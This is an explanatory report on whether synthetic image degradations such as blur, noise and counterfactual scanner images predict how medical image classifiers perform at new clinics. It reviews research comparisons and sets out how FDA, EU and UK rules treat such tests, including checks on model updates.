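Both tests correctly predict that all three classifiers will get worse. The blur test also ranks them correctly, but it understates the losses. With a pass mark of 4 points, all three would pass the blur test, although B and C lose more than 4 points at the clinic. The noise test predicts the average loss exactly but ranks the classifiers in reverse order.

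If a synthetic degradation resembles the real change at a new clinic but is too weak, the test will tend to rank classifiers correctly but underestimate how much their performance drops. A developer can fix this by raising the severity. If the degradation exposes a different weakness from the one that matters at the clinic, changing the severity will not reliably correct the ranking.

Researchers use different statistics to measure how well a test predicts changes in performance at a new clinic. The Pearson correlation, *r*, measures how closely predicted and real changes follow a straight line, but not whether their sizes match. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs of results that the test ranks in the right order minus the share it ranks in the wrong order. The mean absolute error measures how far predicted changes are from real ones, but it makes a test look better than it is when performance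 changes little. If the real loss is half a point, a test that always predicts no change is wrong by only half a point.

### The Imperial College comparison

The most direct medical evidence comes from Stammel and colleagues at Imperial College London, who in May 2026 compared simple operators, counterfactual images and real images from other scanners. They trained a ResNet-50, a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer three times each, with different random seeds.

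For chest X-rays, the networks were trained to detect pneumonia on PadChest images from one scanner manufacturer, either Philips or IDC, and then tested on images from the other. In separate experiments, the test patients differed from the training patients in recorded sex, or in both sex and scanner. The researchers selected the real test images so that age groups and pneumonia rates matched those of the original test set. This left 6,179 Philips images, 121 with pneumonia, and 2,542 IDC images, 153 with pneumonia.

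The simple tests applied gamma, contrast, brightness, sharpness and Gaussian blur operators, each at one fixed strength, to the original test images. The counterfactual test used a generative model to simulate how the same patients' images would look if taken on the other scanner.

The researchers scored pneumonia detection by average precision, which summarises across all thresholds the share of flagged images that are truly positive. Random guessing scores about the same as the disease rate, which here was 2% or 6%. Matching the pneumonia rates was essential because a difference in prevalence alone would have changed the score.

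#### Chest X-rays

Across the 18 results for a change of scanner, the counterfactual test had a correlation of 0.93 with the real change, compared with 0.30 for sharpness, the best simple operator. Kendall's τ was 0.49 for the counterfactual test and 0.13 for sharpness, which means the counterfactual test ranked about 75% of pairs correctly and sharpness about 57%.

Classifiers trained on IDC images did substantially worse on Philips images, and every simple operator underestimated the drop. Classifiers trained on Philips images did better on IDC images, possibly because pneumonia is easier to detect in those images. The counterfactual test predicted this improvement, but the simple operators did not. An operator that only makes images harder to read could not predict such a gain.

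The table gives the mean absolute error of the predictions. The first four rows are in average precision, and the last three, for mammograms, are in AUC.

| New scanner or patients | Best simple operator | Worst simple operator | Counterfactual images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philips | 0.041 (sharpness) | 0.045 (brightness, blur) | 0.017 |
| IDC | 0.031 (blur) | 0.086 (brightness) | 0.032 |
| Male patients | 0.018 (brightness) | 0.027 (blur) | 0.013 |
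| Female patients | 0.017 (gamma) | 0.037 (brightness) | 0.011 |
| Senographe 2000D | 0.033 (gamma) | 0.040 (contrast) | 0.031 |
| Lorad Selenia | 0.004 (contrast, sharpness, blur) | 0.006 (gamma) | 0.007 |
| Clearview CSm | 0.013 (gamma) | 0.019 (contrast) | 0.003 |

Blur predicted performance on IDC images about as accurately as the counterfactual test did, with errors of 0.031 and 0.032 respectively, even though it did not correctly predict the direction of the change. Brightness was the best simple predictor for male patients but the worst for female patients and IDC images, so a developer could not have known in advance which result to trust.

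These errors could mislead a regulator in both directions. A device could pass the simple tests and then lose about four points more on Philips images than the tests predicted. Another could fail the brightness test and then improve on IDC images.

For recorded sex, the counterfactual test's results correlated with the real change at 0.85, compared with about 0.47 for the best simple operator, and the test predicted the direction of that change for 83% of results. When scanner and sex changed together, the correlations were 0.95 and 0.44. The counterfactual test had the lowest mean error in all four combined experiments, though sometimes by a small margin. For women imaged on Philips machines, its error was 0.008, compared with 0.011 for the brightness operator.

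#### Mammograms

The mammogram networks sorted breasts into four density categories, so this experiment did not measure cancer detection. The researchers trained them on images from a Selenia Dimensions machine and tested them on images from three other machine models. Tests with the simple operators suggested that performance would barely change, but real performance fell by amounts that varied between machines.

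The counterfactual test correctly predicted the direction of the change in performance for 96% of results, but its predictions had a correlation of only 0.69 with the real change. On the Senographe 2000D it underestimated the fall in performance, and its error was close to that of the gamma operator. On the Lorad Selenia all five simple operators had smaller errors than the counterfactual test, probably because performance there barely changed, so any test that predicted no change would have a small error.

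#### What the correlation of 0.93 rests on

The 18 scanner results for chest X-rays come from only two changes, Philips to IDC and IDC to Philips. Several results share a network design and a set of test images, so they are not independent, and Stammel and colleagues report no significance tests for this reason. A test that correctly predicts a fall in performance for one change and a rise for the other can have a high correlation even if it cannot distinguish between classifiers that face the same change.

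Counting pairs shows how much this matters. Eighteen results make 153 pairs, and 81 of those pairs compare a move to Philips with a move to IDC. If every classifier got worse on Philips images and better on IDC images, a test that predicted only those directions would order all 81 correctly. Ordering the other 72 by coin toss would then give:

$$\tau \approx \frac{81 + 0}{153} = 0.53$$

The reported value is 0.49, so the scanner experiment gives no sign that counterfactual images can identify which classifier will perform best on a particular new scanner. In the other chest X-ray experiments, the τ values of 0.70 for sex and 0.83 for combined changes exceed the 0.53 and 0.77 that this reasoning would give, so the test must have ranked some classifiers correctly within the same change.

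The comparison also put the simple operators at a disadvantage, because each was applied at a single severity for every classifier and scanner. The researchers acknowledge that the best severity probably varies. Dünkel and colleagues found that severity can also affect the ranking, in tests on everyday images.

More importantly, the simple operators contained no information about the new scanner, whereas the generator had trained on images from it. Some of the counterfactual test's advantage may therefore come from that information rather than from the generator. A fairer comparison would set the operators to match the sharpness, noise and brightness of the new scanner's images. Stammel and colleagues did not test this, and they describe their five operators as representative examples, not an exhaustive set of prediction methods.

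Matching the patients held the age mix and pneumonia rate constant, which removed much of what makes a new clinic different. The result therefore concerns a change of scanner, and neither kind of test would predict the effect of a change in prevalence.

### The dispute over ordinary photographs

Computer scientists had already debated this question using far more models. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 networks on altered photographs and on new, unaltered ones. The networks are now old, but the study shows why a simple correlation between test scores can mislead.

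Better networks tend to do better on every test. Among 78 standard networks, accuracy on the original ImageNet test set predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of it, almost perfectly. Two sets of scores can therefore correlate strongly without either measuring robustness. To separate the two, Taori and colleagues fitted a curve β that gives the expected accuracy on new images for a network with a given ordinary accuracy. A network's effective robustness is the amount by which it beats that expectation:

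$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{new}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{original}}(f)\big)$$

Effective robustness to image corruptions correlated at only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, so one explained about 6% of the variation in the other. Some single operators, including brightness and Gaussian blur, predicted it better than the average did. But networks trained with brightness changes or blur did not become substantially more robust to the new photographs in ImageNetV2. An operator can therefore predict performance among networks that never trained on it, but stop predicting it once developers train on it.

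In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) disputed the broader conclusion. They collected 1,000 photographs that were blurry when taken, and every type of method that helped on ImageNet-C's artificial corruptions also helped on these. ImageNetV2 contains ordinary new photographs, so there was less reason to expect blur and noise tests to predict performance on it.

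Other experiments support a limited version of this claim. A network trained to recognise types of shop from North American street photographs had an error rate of 27.2% on similar images, 28.6% on images from an older camera and 56.7% on images from France. Training with AugMix, which mixes several simple image changes, lowered the error rate on French images only to 55.4%. By analogy, a blur test might help predict the effect of a less sharp detector, but it is unlikely to predict the effect of different patients or medical practice.

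More recent work shows that an operator's name is a poor guide to what scores on the images it alters predict. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) tested networks that label every pixel of a driving scene, comparing their scores on artificially altered scenes with their scores on real scenes in bad weather or at night.

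| Artificial change | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 operators | All adverse conditions | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did. The brightness operator's weak link with night driving is less surprising, because the operator lightens images. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the average correlation of 0.76 that synthetic corruptions are generally a reasonable proxy for real conditions. However, they correlated raw scores without adjusting for each network's performance on clear scenes, so much of that correlation may reflect the networks' general quality.

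The choice of operators also affects how well an average score predicts robustness. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) groups operators by how much robustness to one carries over to another. Sets of operators predicted robustness to natural shifts better than existing benchmarks did when they were chosen with regard to the number of groups, the balance between groups and the total number of operators. A medical test with four kinds of noise and one kind of blur may mostly measure tolerance of noise.

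### Medical evidence for and against

The clearest medical evidence for simple operators comes from a wrist X-ray study by Lin and colleagues. Shrinking the images predicted most of the accuracy lost on real screenshots, but a new scanner is much harder to imitate than a screenshot.

The *CheXphoto* dataset (Phillips, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2020) could extend this kind of comparison. The researchers displayed 10,507 chest X-rays on a monitor and photographed them with a phone, changing the room, lighting and screen between batches. They also made artificial versions of the same X-rays with glare, tilt and the wavy moiré patterns that appear in photographs of screens. Because both versions share the same patients and labels, a researcher could run several classifiers on them and test whether each one's performance loss on the artificial photographs predicts its loss on the real ones. The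 paper reports no classifier results.

Other medical evidence suggests that no single robustness score could predict performance at every clinic. In Rafferty and Rajan's tests on four chest X-ray collections, the loss of performance depended more on which collections supplied the training and test images than on the network design. No design was consistently robust. A ResNet50 was the best of their networks on NIH images, but its sensitivity on the Boston images was 0.001. A standard blur test gives the same result whichever clinic will use the device, so it can't account for differences between clinics.

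In the liver MRI study by Pritha and colleagues, training with alterations such as blur and noise did not improve overall performance on unseen scanners. The C index rose from 0.683 to 0.704 on the Siemens Aera but fell from 0.680 to 0.622 on the Siemens Skyra and from 0.578 to 0.567 on the Philips Ingenia. The 95% interval for the overall change runs from a loss of 0.073 to a gain of 0.002, so the training may have reduced performance and at best improved it very little.

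The study did not test the networks on altered images, so it cannot show whether their tolerance of blur and noise also improved. Training a network on such changes usually improves that tolerance. If it did here, a degradation test would have favoured the version that did no better on new scanners.

Pritha and colleagues tried another quick check, measuring how easily a classifier could identify the scanner from each model's internal representation of an image. Across 13 such representations, this did not significantly predict performance on unseen scanners either.

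### Training on the operators in the test

Developers routinely alter training images at random, a practice called data augmentation, to make a network less sensitive to irrelevant changes. If they use the same operators as the degradation test, the network learns to recognise pneumonia in images with that particular damage. Its test score rises, but it may perform no better on a scanner that changes images in another way. Stammel and colleagues' networks were trained with blurring and random colour changes, which may help explain why the simple tests found so little loss of performance.

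Training on altered images can improve a classifier's score on a test that uses the same kinds of alteration. Chuah, Yan and colleagues (*Towards the Generation of Medical Imaging Classifiers Robust to Common Perturbations*, 2024) trained ten networks to detect pneumonia on small chest X-rays, first on clean images and then with half of the training images altered by noise, contrast, rotation, tilt or blur. On test images with random combinations of the same five changes, training with altered images lowered the error rate by 9.9 percentage points. On breast ultrasound images, the reduction was 5.2 points.

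Training on a different kind of alteration helped much less. When Chuah and colleagues trained networks on adversarial noise, which consists of tiny changes designed to cause mistakes, the networks deteriorated under rotation, tilt and blur much as networks trained on clean images did. The researchers did not test any of the networks at a new clinic, and they say that clinical validation is still necessary.

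#### Why removing the exact operator is not enough

Even if a developer leaves the test's operators out of training, other training augmentations can resemble them and improve the test score. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) shows this with networks trained on small photographs overlaid with shifted copies of themselves. The training included no motion blur, but the networks became much better at handling it, because several overlaid copies look like a blurred image. Training with colour changes gave no such benefit.

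They then measured how similar the training alterations were to the test operators. A separate network converted each image into a list of numbers, and they represented each alteration by the average change it made to those numbers. For most operators, error was lower when the nearest training alteration was closer to the test operator. Only a small share of the training images had to resemble the test. In one experiment, error on images with impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained that noise.

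Mintun and colleagues tested how far the gains extended by building a second benchmark from ten operators unlike those in ImageNet-C. They set the severities so that a network with ordinary training had about the same error rate on both benchmarks. The table shows error rates in per cent.

| Training method | ImageNet-C | Dissimilar operators | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on dissimilar operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
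| Ordinary training | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |

Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the training images, did as well as AugMix on the familiar benchmark, so a regulator who saw only that result could not distinguish the two methods. On types of degradation unlike those in the benchmark, Patch Gaussian lost nearly all of its advantage, while AugMix kept more than half.

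Mintun and colleagues suggest that robustness carries over from an artificial change to a real one when a network represents the two similarly. They also suggest that the teams of Taori and Hendrycks used real images that differed in how closely they matched the artificial changes in this way, which may explain the dispute between them.

#### Holding operators out

Mintun and colleagues recommend splitting operators the way developers already split patients, using some for training and keeping others for the final test. When Di Salvo and colleagues held out whole families of operators in this way, the average gain in AUC more than halved, to 4.0 points. On one microscopy dataset, it fell from 9.3 points to 0.9. RandAugment, a general-purpose augmentation method, raised AUC by 3.9 points on average. The medical operators therefore showed almost no advantage over RandAugment when the network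 was tested on operators it had not trained on, although RandAugment itself includes brightness and contrast changes that resemble some of the test operators.

For an approval test, someone other than the developer should choose the held-out alterations. They need to differ from the training alterations in effect as well as in name. Gaussian blur would not count as held out for a network trained on defocus blur, because both soften the image. Suitable alterations for a chest X-ray classifier might include edge enhancement, a local contrast adjustment or an uneven background. Once the developer has retrained the network in response to the results, those alterations are no longer held out, and the next version needs new ones.

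Comparing scores on familiar and held-out operators also requires the two sets to be equally difficult. If the held-out operators are harsher, a larger fall in accuracy on them proves nothing about training. Mintun and colleagues matched the difficulty of the two sets using a network that had trained on neither.

Developers can still reasonably train on realistic damage. Dünkel and colleagues retrained a network on an equal mix of generated and original photographs, and it improved on real photographs with a similar shift. If clinics produce blurred X-rays, a network trained on blur may work better for their patients. A developer who claims only that a device tolerates a stated amount of blur can fairly train on blur and test on blurred images from new patients. Held-out operators are necessary when the developer cites the result as evidence of robustness to changes that the test did not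 include.

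## What regulators ask for and accept

No FDA rule for skin, eye or radiology classifiers requires a developer to test on synthetically blurred images, and none forbids it. How much such a test counts therefore depends on which requirement the developer uses it to meet and whether that requirement is binding. Regulations are binding, and for moderate-risk devices they often include special controls, which are the tests and warnings that the FDA requires for one type of device. Final guidance gives the FDA's current recommendations, but manufacturers can satisfy the law in another way. Draft guidance gives recommendations that the FDA may still change.

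### The draft guidance on AI devices

The FDA comments most directly on altered images in its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices. The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when the agency listed it among its top priorities for fiscal 2027 (Taylor, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, 2026).

In an appendix to the draft, the FDA notes that image classifiers may be sensitive to shifts, rotations, changes in light intensity and random noise. It expects this could be common in software that relies on an ordinary smartphone camera. The comment is in a passage on precision studies, which measure how much a device's output varies over repeated measurements of the same patient. Repeatability is agreement between results when the operator and device stay the same, and reproducibility is agreement when they change.

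The agency suggests summarising the precision of a continuous output, such as a probability score, with the standard deviation and the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). Suppose a nurse photographs one mole five times and the software returns 0.52, 0.49, 0.55, 0.47 and 0.52 (invented figures). The mean is 0.51, the standard deviation is 0.03 and the coefficient of variation is 6%. Even with this small variation, a threshold of 0.50 would give the patient three positive results and two negative ones.

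A precision study doesn't measure accuracy, because it doesn't use a reference standard. Software that gave every patient a score of 0.60 would have perfect precision and no diagnostic value. A developer who reports only how far scores move under added noise has done a kind of precision study, and still has to show how many diagnoses become wrong.

Simulated noise covers only part of what a precision study measures. In a simple model, the variance of the score for one patient is the sum of three parts:

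$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}} = \sigma^2_{\text{operator}} + \sigma^2_{\text{device}} + \sigma^2_{\text{repeat}}$$

Repeated photographs vary because nurses hold the camera differently and cameras process images differently. Photographs taken by the same nurse with the same camera also differ slightly, and added noise and brightness changes imitate some of that variation. If real repeated photographs gave a total standard deviation of 0.05 and the simulated changes gave 0.02, the simulation would account for 16% of the variance (0.0004 of 0.0025).

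In the draft, the FDA acknowledges that repeated imaging can be too harmful when it involves radiation, and that not every diagnostic device needs a precision study. Simulated noise is most useful when radiation rules out repeated imaging. But the FDA does not say that developers must then use simulation instead, so a developer of X-ray software could follow the draft without repeating scans or simulating noise.

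#### Where simulated data could fit

Two other passages allow more use of degradation tests. The FDA recommends that validation cover the model's robustness to "reasonably foreseeable changes in input data and conditions of use", to an extent that depends on the risk. It also accepts phantoms, simulated data or contrived data, as well as clinical data, in studies of repeatability and reproducibility. A blur test with limits based on measurements from clinics would suit the robustness recommendation well, because the measurements show that such blur is foreseeable.

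For the main accuracy study, the draft recommends processing test data only in ways that represent the data the device will encounter in real use. The draft contrasts this with the cleaning of training data, so the recommendation is probably meant mainly to stop developers from cleaning the test set. It also gives developers a reason not to mix artificially blurred copies into that set, unless they can show that clinics produce such images at the same rate. It is safer to report the degradation test separately and leave the main test images as the clinics produced them.

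Those images should generally come from sites that supplied no development data. The FDA suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites "may be appropriate", and it wants results broken down by site and by imaging equipment. Three is a small sample, since a classifier that passes at three randomly chosen clinics could still fail at more than half of all clinics. But a degradation test on one hospital's archive covers only one site.

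For devices that help clinicians read medical images, the agency says the main evidence is typically a reader study. A degradation test of the software alone can't show whether a radiologist would notice and overrule a wrong answer on a blurred image.

#### Is a blurred scan synthetic data?

The draft defines synthetic data as artificially created data with new values, generally meant to resemble patient data without containing "any real or specific information about individuals". A fully simulated mammogram from M-SYNTH fits this definition. A blurred scan fits it poorly, because its pixel values are new but the anatomy and diagnosis still belong to a real patient. Counterfactual images also fit it poorly, because they too start from a real patient's scan.

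The FDA recommends that anyone who submits synthetic data explain fully how they generated the data and why the data suit the purpose. To persuade a reviewer, the developer of a degradation test would need to give much the same explanation, whether or not altered scans are classified as synthetic data. It would cover the degradation operator, the stage of the imaging chain at which the tester applied it, and the clinic measurements used to set its range.

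The draft also recommends describing any data augmentation used in development. A reviewer could then see whether the developer trained the classifier on the same alterations it was later tested on. Developers who are unsure how the FDA would treat a degradation test can ask through its feedback process, the Q-Submission Program, before running the test. The FDA particularly encourages early discussion of novel validation methods.

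### The binding rule for skin-lesion software

The strongest binding requirement for tests under difficult conditions concerns skin cancer. The FDA's *General and Plastic Surgery Devices* (2026), an order that took effect on April 24, 2026, moved two kinds of device from the high-risk class to the moderate-risk class and set special controls for them. The resulting regulation, 21 CFR 878.1820, covers software that helps physicians trained in skin cancer assess a lesion they already find suspicious. It does not cover phone apps for the public, and the FDA had authorised no such app for skin lesions when it published the order.

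One special control, which the FDA added after proposing the rule in 2022, requires performance testing to demonstrate precision "across operators and challenging use conditions". The regulation doesn't define challenging conditions, but for a skin camera they could plausibly include poor light, hair over the lesion, a moving patient or a curved body site such as the ear. A developer could simulate poor light, but differences between operators are harder to simulate because an operator's habits affect framing, angle, pressure and focus together. Photographs of the same lesions taken by real users would be much more convincing evidence.

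Another control requires developers to test whether the software works with specific image acquisition hardware. They must describe the compatible hardware, the datasets and the test protocols. The law requires them to specify these protocols in advance, whereas the draft guidance only recommends pre-specification. A degradation test could help a developer choose which cameras to test, for example by finding the resolution at which accuracy starts to fall. Showing that the software works with a particular camera still requires images from that camera, since its colour processing and lens can differ from anything in the simulation.

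The order also links each risk to the tests that reduce it.

| Risk | Tests and controls that the FDA lists |
|---|---|
| False negative or false positive results | Clinical performance testing, post-market surveillance, non-clinical performance testing, labelling |
| Use error | Precision testing, human factors testing, labelling |
| Device failure or malfunction | Non-clinical performance testing, precision testing, software checks, labelling |

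The row for wrong results does not include precision testing. A developer who classed a degradation test as precision evidence would be addressing misuse and malfunction, and would need other evidence that the diagnoses are correct. Compatibility tests are part of non-clinical performance testing, which that row does include, but together with clinical testing.

Clinical testing must show that physicians using the device classify lesions more accurately than physicians without it. On its own, the software must detect at least 90% of lesions with high potential to spread, unless the developer can give a clinical reason for accepting less. Representative users, such as dermatologists, must select the lesions, and the developer must justify the number and range of benign lesions that resemble cancer.

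One commenter wanted the lower end of the confidence interval to exceed 90%. The final text requires testing to "demonstrate" 90% sensitivity and doesn't mention a confidence limit. Software that detects 95 of 100 melanomas could therefore meet the final requirement but fail the commenter's, because its sensitivity is 95% but the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is about 89%.

When a panel of outside advisers to the FDA discussed the proposed change in 2022, most members disagreed that there was enough information to set special controls, and several wanted studies of the devices in ordinary use. The FDA went ahead but added post-market surveillance, which applies unless it finds the premarket evidence sufficient. It generally expects the first patient to enrol within 6 months of protocol approval and the last within 36 months. The panel was concerned that the devices might perform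 differently in use than in studies of stored cases, and a degradation test on stored images does not remove that concern.

### How radiology rules differ

Most image classifiers that the FDA reviews are for radiology, and their special controls are less explicit about difficult conditions. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Diagnostic Devices* has separate binding rules for software that characterises suspicious lesions, marks possible abnormalities, prioritises urgent scans, or both detects and diagnoses disease. None of the four rules mentions a precision study or a test with altered images.

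Regulators require something closer to external validation than a synthetic degradation test. The test data must include enough cases from important groups, including groups defined by how the images were acquired, to estimate performance and its uncertainty in each group. Blurring 500 scans from one manufacturer's machines adds no cases from another manufacturer's. For software that both detects and diagnoses, the test set must also represent the typical patient population. Developers may add cases only to make important groups large enough, which leaves little room for artificially degraded copies in the main test.

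The same chapter does require evidence of precision for some radiology devices. Software that measures liver iron from MRI scans to guide drug treatment must show the bias, precision, repeatability and reproducibility of its measurements. Its labelling must also tell users how to check images before processing them. The distinction follows the FDA's reasoning in the draft guidance that a device estimating a defined measurement may need a precision study. A liver iron value that changes between two scans on the same day is plainly a measurement error, but a cancer classifier's score can vary just as much without anyone noticing, because most users see only the final category.

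The same demand is stricter for eye disease software. 21 CFR 886.1100, the binding rule for software that diagnoses disease from retinal images, requires developers to use clinical data to evaluate how much performance varies with the user and the camera. Artificially blurred photographs would not meet that requirement, however realistic the blur. The rule also forbids treating several samples from one patient as independent without good reason. A developer who counts 20 blurred copies of one photograph as 20 patients makes this error.

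| Device type | Variability testing | Other requirement on image conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Skin-lesion software | Precision across operators and challenging conditions | Pre-specified tests with specific hardware |
| Retinal diagnostic software | Clinical data on variation between users and cameras | Testing under anticipated conditions of use |
| Liver iron measurement | Precision, repeatability and reproducibility | Instructions for checking images |
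| Radiology detection, diagnosis and triage | None named | Enough cases for each group of acquisition conditions |

#### Turning a test result into a warning

Degradation tests fit more naturally in the labelling of radiology software. All four rules require the manufacturer to describe situations in which the device may fail or perform below expectations, and give poor image quality as an example. A pre-specified test could support a specific warning, such as a statement that the manufacturer has not shown acceptable sensitivity for images with more than 0.5 mm of blur. This would be much more useful than "Do not use on poor-quality images", which leaves each hospital to guess what counts as poor.

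A radiologist can't judge half a millimetre of blur by eye, so the product would also need software to measure it. The manufacturer would have to test that software too, including how often it rejects usable images. The rule for triage software requires the labelling to state the requirements for input images, and a measured blur limit could also be stated there.

In December 2025, the FDA announced that it had received a petition to exempt all four types of radiology software from 510(k) review when certain conditions were met. AuntMinnie's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* reports that the agency rejected the petition's arguments, and that it cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices through 510(k) review in 2025. If the petition had succeeded, more manufacturers could have decided for themselves whether their tests were good enough, without a reviewer checking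 the protocol before sale.

### What public device documents show

The FDA publishes summaries and orders for many of the devices it authorises. These documents condense a much longer file and often omit the details of bench tests, so a manufacturer may have tested with degraded images even if the summary does not mention them. The documents still show which kinds of evidence the manufacturer and the agency considered worth describing.

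The clearest recent example of simulated evidence is for an image enhancer, not a classifier. In April 2026 the FDA cleared SubtleHD-CT, a neural network that enhances CT scans. The manufacturer, Subtle Medical, measured noise, sharpness and the accuracy of CT numbers only on phantoms, including a digital one from the FDA's imaging laboratory. It used simulated lesions to estimate how easily a reader could detect a faint target. The lesions in the digital phantom ranged from a 3 mm disc that differed from its background by 14 HU to a 10 mm disc that differed by 3 HU. The phantom tests used doses from 0.2 to 20.6 mGy, a hundredfold range that no hospital could ethically repeat on one patient.

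In addition to phantom tests, Subtle Medical ran a reader study on real scans from five scanner manufacturers, covering 64 image reconstruction settings and patients aged 3 to 90. These scans came from sources that had supplied no training data. The phantom tests measured physical image quality under controlled conditions, while the reader study tested image quality on the variety of scans that hospitals produce.

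The summary is also unusually clear about the limits of the bench evidence. The phantom measurements covered scans reconstructed with filtered back projection, an older standard method, and the manufacturer warns that performance with newer reconstruction methods may be unknown. Classifier developers could likewise name the image processing that their degradation test did not cover.

The precedent has limits for classifiers because they output a diagnosis rather than an image. Physical measurements of noise and sharpness are directly relevant to an enhancer's purpose, which is to produce an image. In the study by Delfino and colleagues, better-looking CT images led radiologists to miss more liver metastases, which is a reason not to treat image quality as a substitute for diagnostic accuracy.

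For devices closer to a classifier, the public documents emphasise real users more. DeepView AI, which the FDA authorised in May 2026, analyses images of burns and highlights tissue unlikely to heal within 21 days. The FDA's order, reproduced in Innolitics' *DEN250028* (2026), repeats the skin-lesion rule's requirements for precision under challenging use conditions and for pre-specified compatibility tests. It also requires clinical testing to show that users assess wounds better with the device than without it. The order sets requirements for this type of device but does not describe how the manufacturer met them, so it does not show whether the manufacturer used simulated images.

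In its order for Allix5, which predicts breast cancer risk from mammograms, the FDA lists other safeguards against inaccurate predictions: clinical performance testing, software checks, labelling and a plan for monitoring the device after sale. Monitoring could detect a change like the one that followed the Aberdeen software upgrade, which no test on stored mammograms would have revealed. According to the draft guidance, however, the FDA generally does not require a monitoring plan for most 510(k) devices.

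### Checking model updates with a fixed set of degraded images

Degradation tests may have a stronger regulatory role after a device reaches the market. Retraining can change how a classifier responds to poor images even if its accuracy on clean images stays the same. D'Amour and colleagues found such differences between networks that differed only in their random seeds. Testing each version on the same set of altered images can reveal such a change quickly, because the patients, diagnoses and degradations stay the same.

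A significant change to a cleared device normally requires a new 510(k). In its skin-lesion order, the FDA says that significant changes are likely to include changes to the algorithm, such as adding training data or moving a threshold. The exception is a change described in a predetermined change control plan, which the manufacturer can make without a new submission once the FDA has authorised the plan. The plan also describes how the manufacturer will test future changes, and the FDA reviews it along with the device. Congress gave these plans a legal basis in December 2022.

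The Code of Federal Regulations' *Radiological machine learning-based quantitative imaging software with predetermined change control plan*, a binding rule published in June 2026, applies to software that takes measurements from scans. For such a plan, the manufacturer must document the planned changes, the methods for developing and validating them, and the risks they create. The test data must be independent of the training data. The labelling must include a version history and explain how users will learn of each change. The rule does not mention degraded images, but a manufacturer could propose testing on them as a validation method.

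For a classifier, the process could work like this:

1. Before the first submission, the manufacturer selects patients whose images it has never used in development, and creates degraded copies at the limits of each range.
2. It stores the altered images themselves, since an update to the image software could change what the same blur setting produces.
3. It runs the version that the FDA cleared and records every result.
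4. For each update, it runs the new version on the same images and compares the results patient by patient.
5. It releases the update only if the loss is within a pass mark stated in the plan, and if the update also passes on a separate set of real, unaltered images.

Suppose the set has 640 patients with the disease. At the blur limit, an update misses 18 patients whom the cleared version detected and detects 10 whom the cleared version missed. Sensitivity falls by 8 in 640, or 1.25 percentage points, and the upper end of the 95% interval for the loss is about 2.9 points. The update passes if the plan allows a loss of 3 points.

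The plan has to compare every update with the version the FDA cleared. If it compared each update only with the previous one, five updates that each lowered sensitivity by 1.25 points could all pass, even though the total loss would be more than 6 points.

The test also becomes less reliable with repeated use. If a manufacturer tries 20 unacceptable versions, each with a 2.5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes could be as high as 40% (1 − 0.975²⁰). The true figure would be lower because versions of the same classifier tend to give similar results. However, engineers who study the failures can also tune the next version to the test patients. The plan could limit the number of attempts, have someone outside the development team run the test, and replace the patients at set intervals. The cleared version would need to be tested on each new set of patients.

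The value of the fixed set depends on what the update changes.

| Planned change | What the degraded images can check | What else the plan needs |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on more images from the same scanners | Whether tolerance of blur and noise has fallen | Independent real images |
| A new threshold | Sensitivity and specificity at each severity | A clinical reason for the new balance |
| Training with added blur | Tolerance of blur in new patients | Operators that the developer did not train on |
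| Support for a new scanner | Obvious weaknesses before real testing | Real images from that scanner |

Adding support for a new scanner is the change manufacturers would most like to make without collecting new data, but it is also the change with the weakest evidence. In Stammel and colleagues' tests on images from Philips machines, simple operators underestimated the loss of performance. A plan that let a manufacturer add scanners based only on blur and noise tests would let that error reach clinics without a new review.

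### Europe, the United Kingdom and China

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation, which is binding now, requires diagnostic devices to have "sufficient accuracy, precision and stability for their intended purpose" and software to give repeatable and reliable results. It does not prescribe a degradation test. In 2020, the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group published advisory guidance that divides the clinical evaluation of software into the scientific link between its output and the disease, its technical performance, and its clinical performance. A degradation test fits most naturally under technical performance, where it can show how reliably the software produces the right output from imperfect input.

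Article 61 of the regulation allows a manufacturer to rely on non-clinical tests alone when clinical data are not appropriate, but the manufacturer has to justify this based on the device's risks, its intended clinical performance and the claims made for it. This would be difficult to justify for a cancer classifier, because its main claim is about patients' diagnoses and suitable patient images usually exist.

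The EU's AI Act adds more specific duties for high-risk AI systems, which include diagnostic software that a notified body must assess, as is the case for most of it. Article 15 requires these systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system or its surroundings. Article 9 requires developers to test them against metrics and thresholds set in advance. Together, these requirements are close to a degradation test with a pre-specified pass mark, but neither article specifies which degradations to apply, how severe they should be, or how much accuracy a system may lose.

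These duties are law but will not apply to AI in medical devices until August 2, 2028, because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them. They may change again before then. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act under which most of the high-risk duties would no longer apply to them directly. For now, a notified body can ask for robustness evidence under the Medical Device Regulation but not under Article 15.

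In Great Britain, the binding law is still the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which derive from older EU directives. They too require programmable devices to be repeatable and reliable, but do not specify how to test an image classifier. The more specific British guidance is advisory. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the FDA and Health Canada jointly published ten principles for machine learning in medical devices in 2021. These include keeping test data independent of training data and testing under clinically relevant conditions. The three agencies added principles for change control plans in 2023. A developer could cite a degradation test under either set of principles, but neither requires one.

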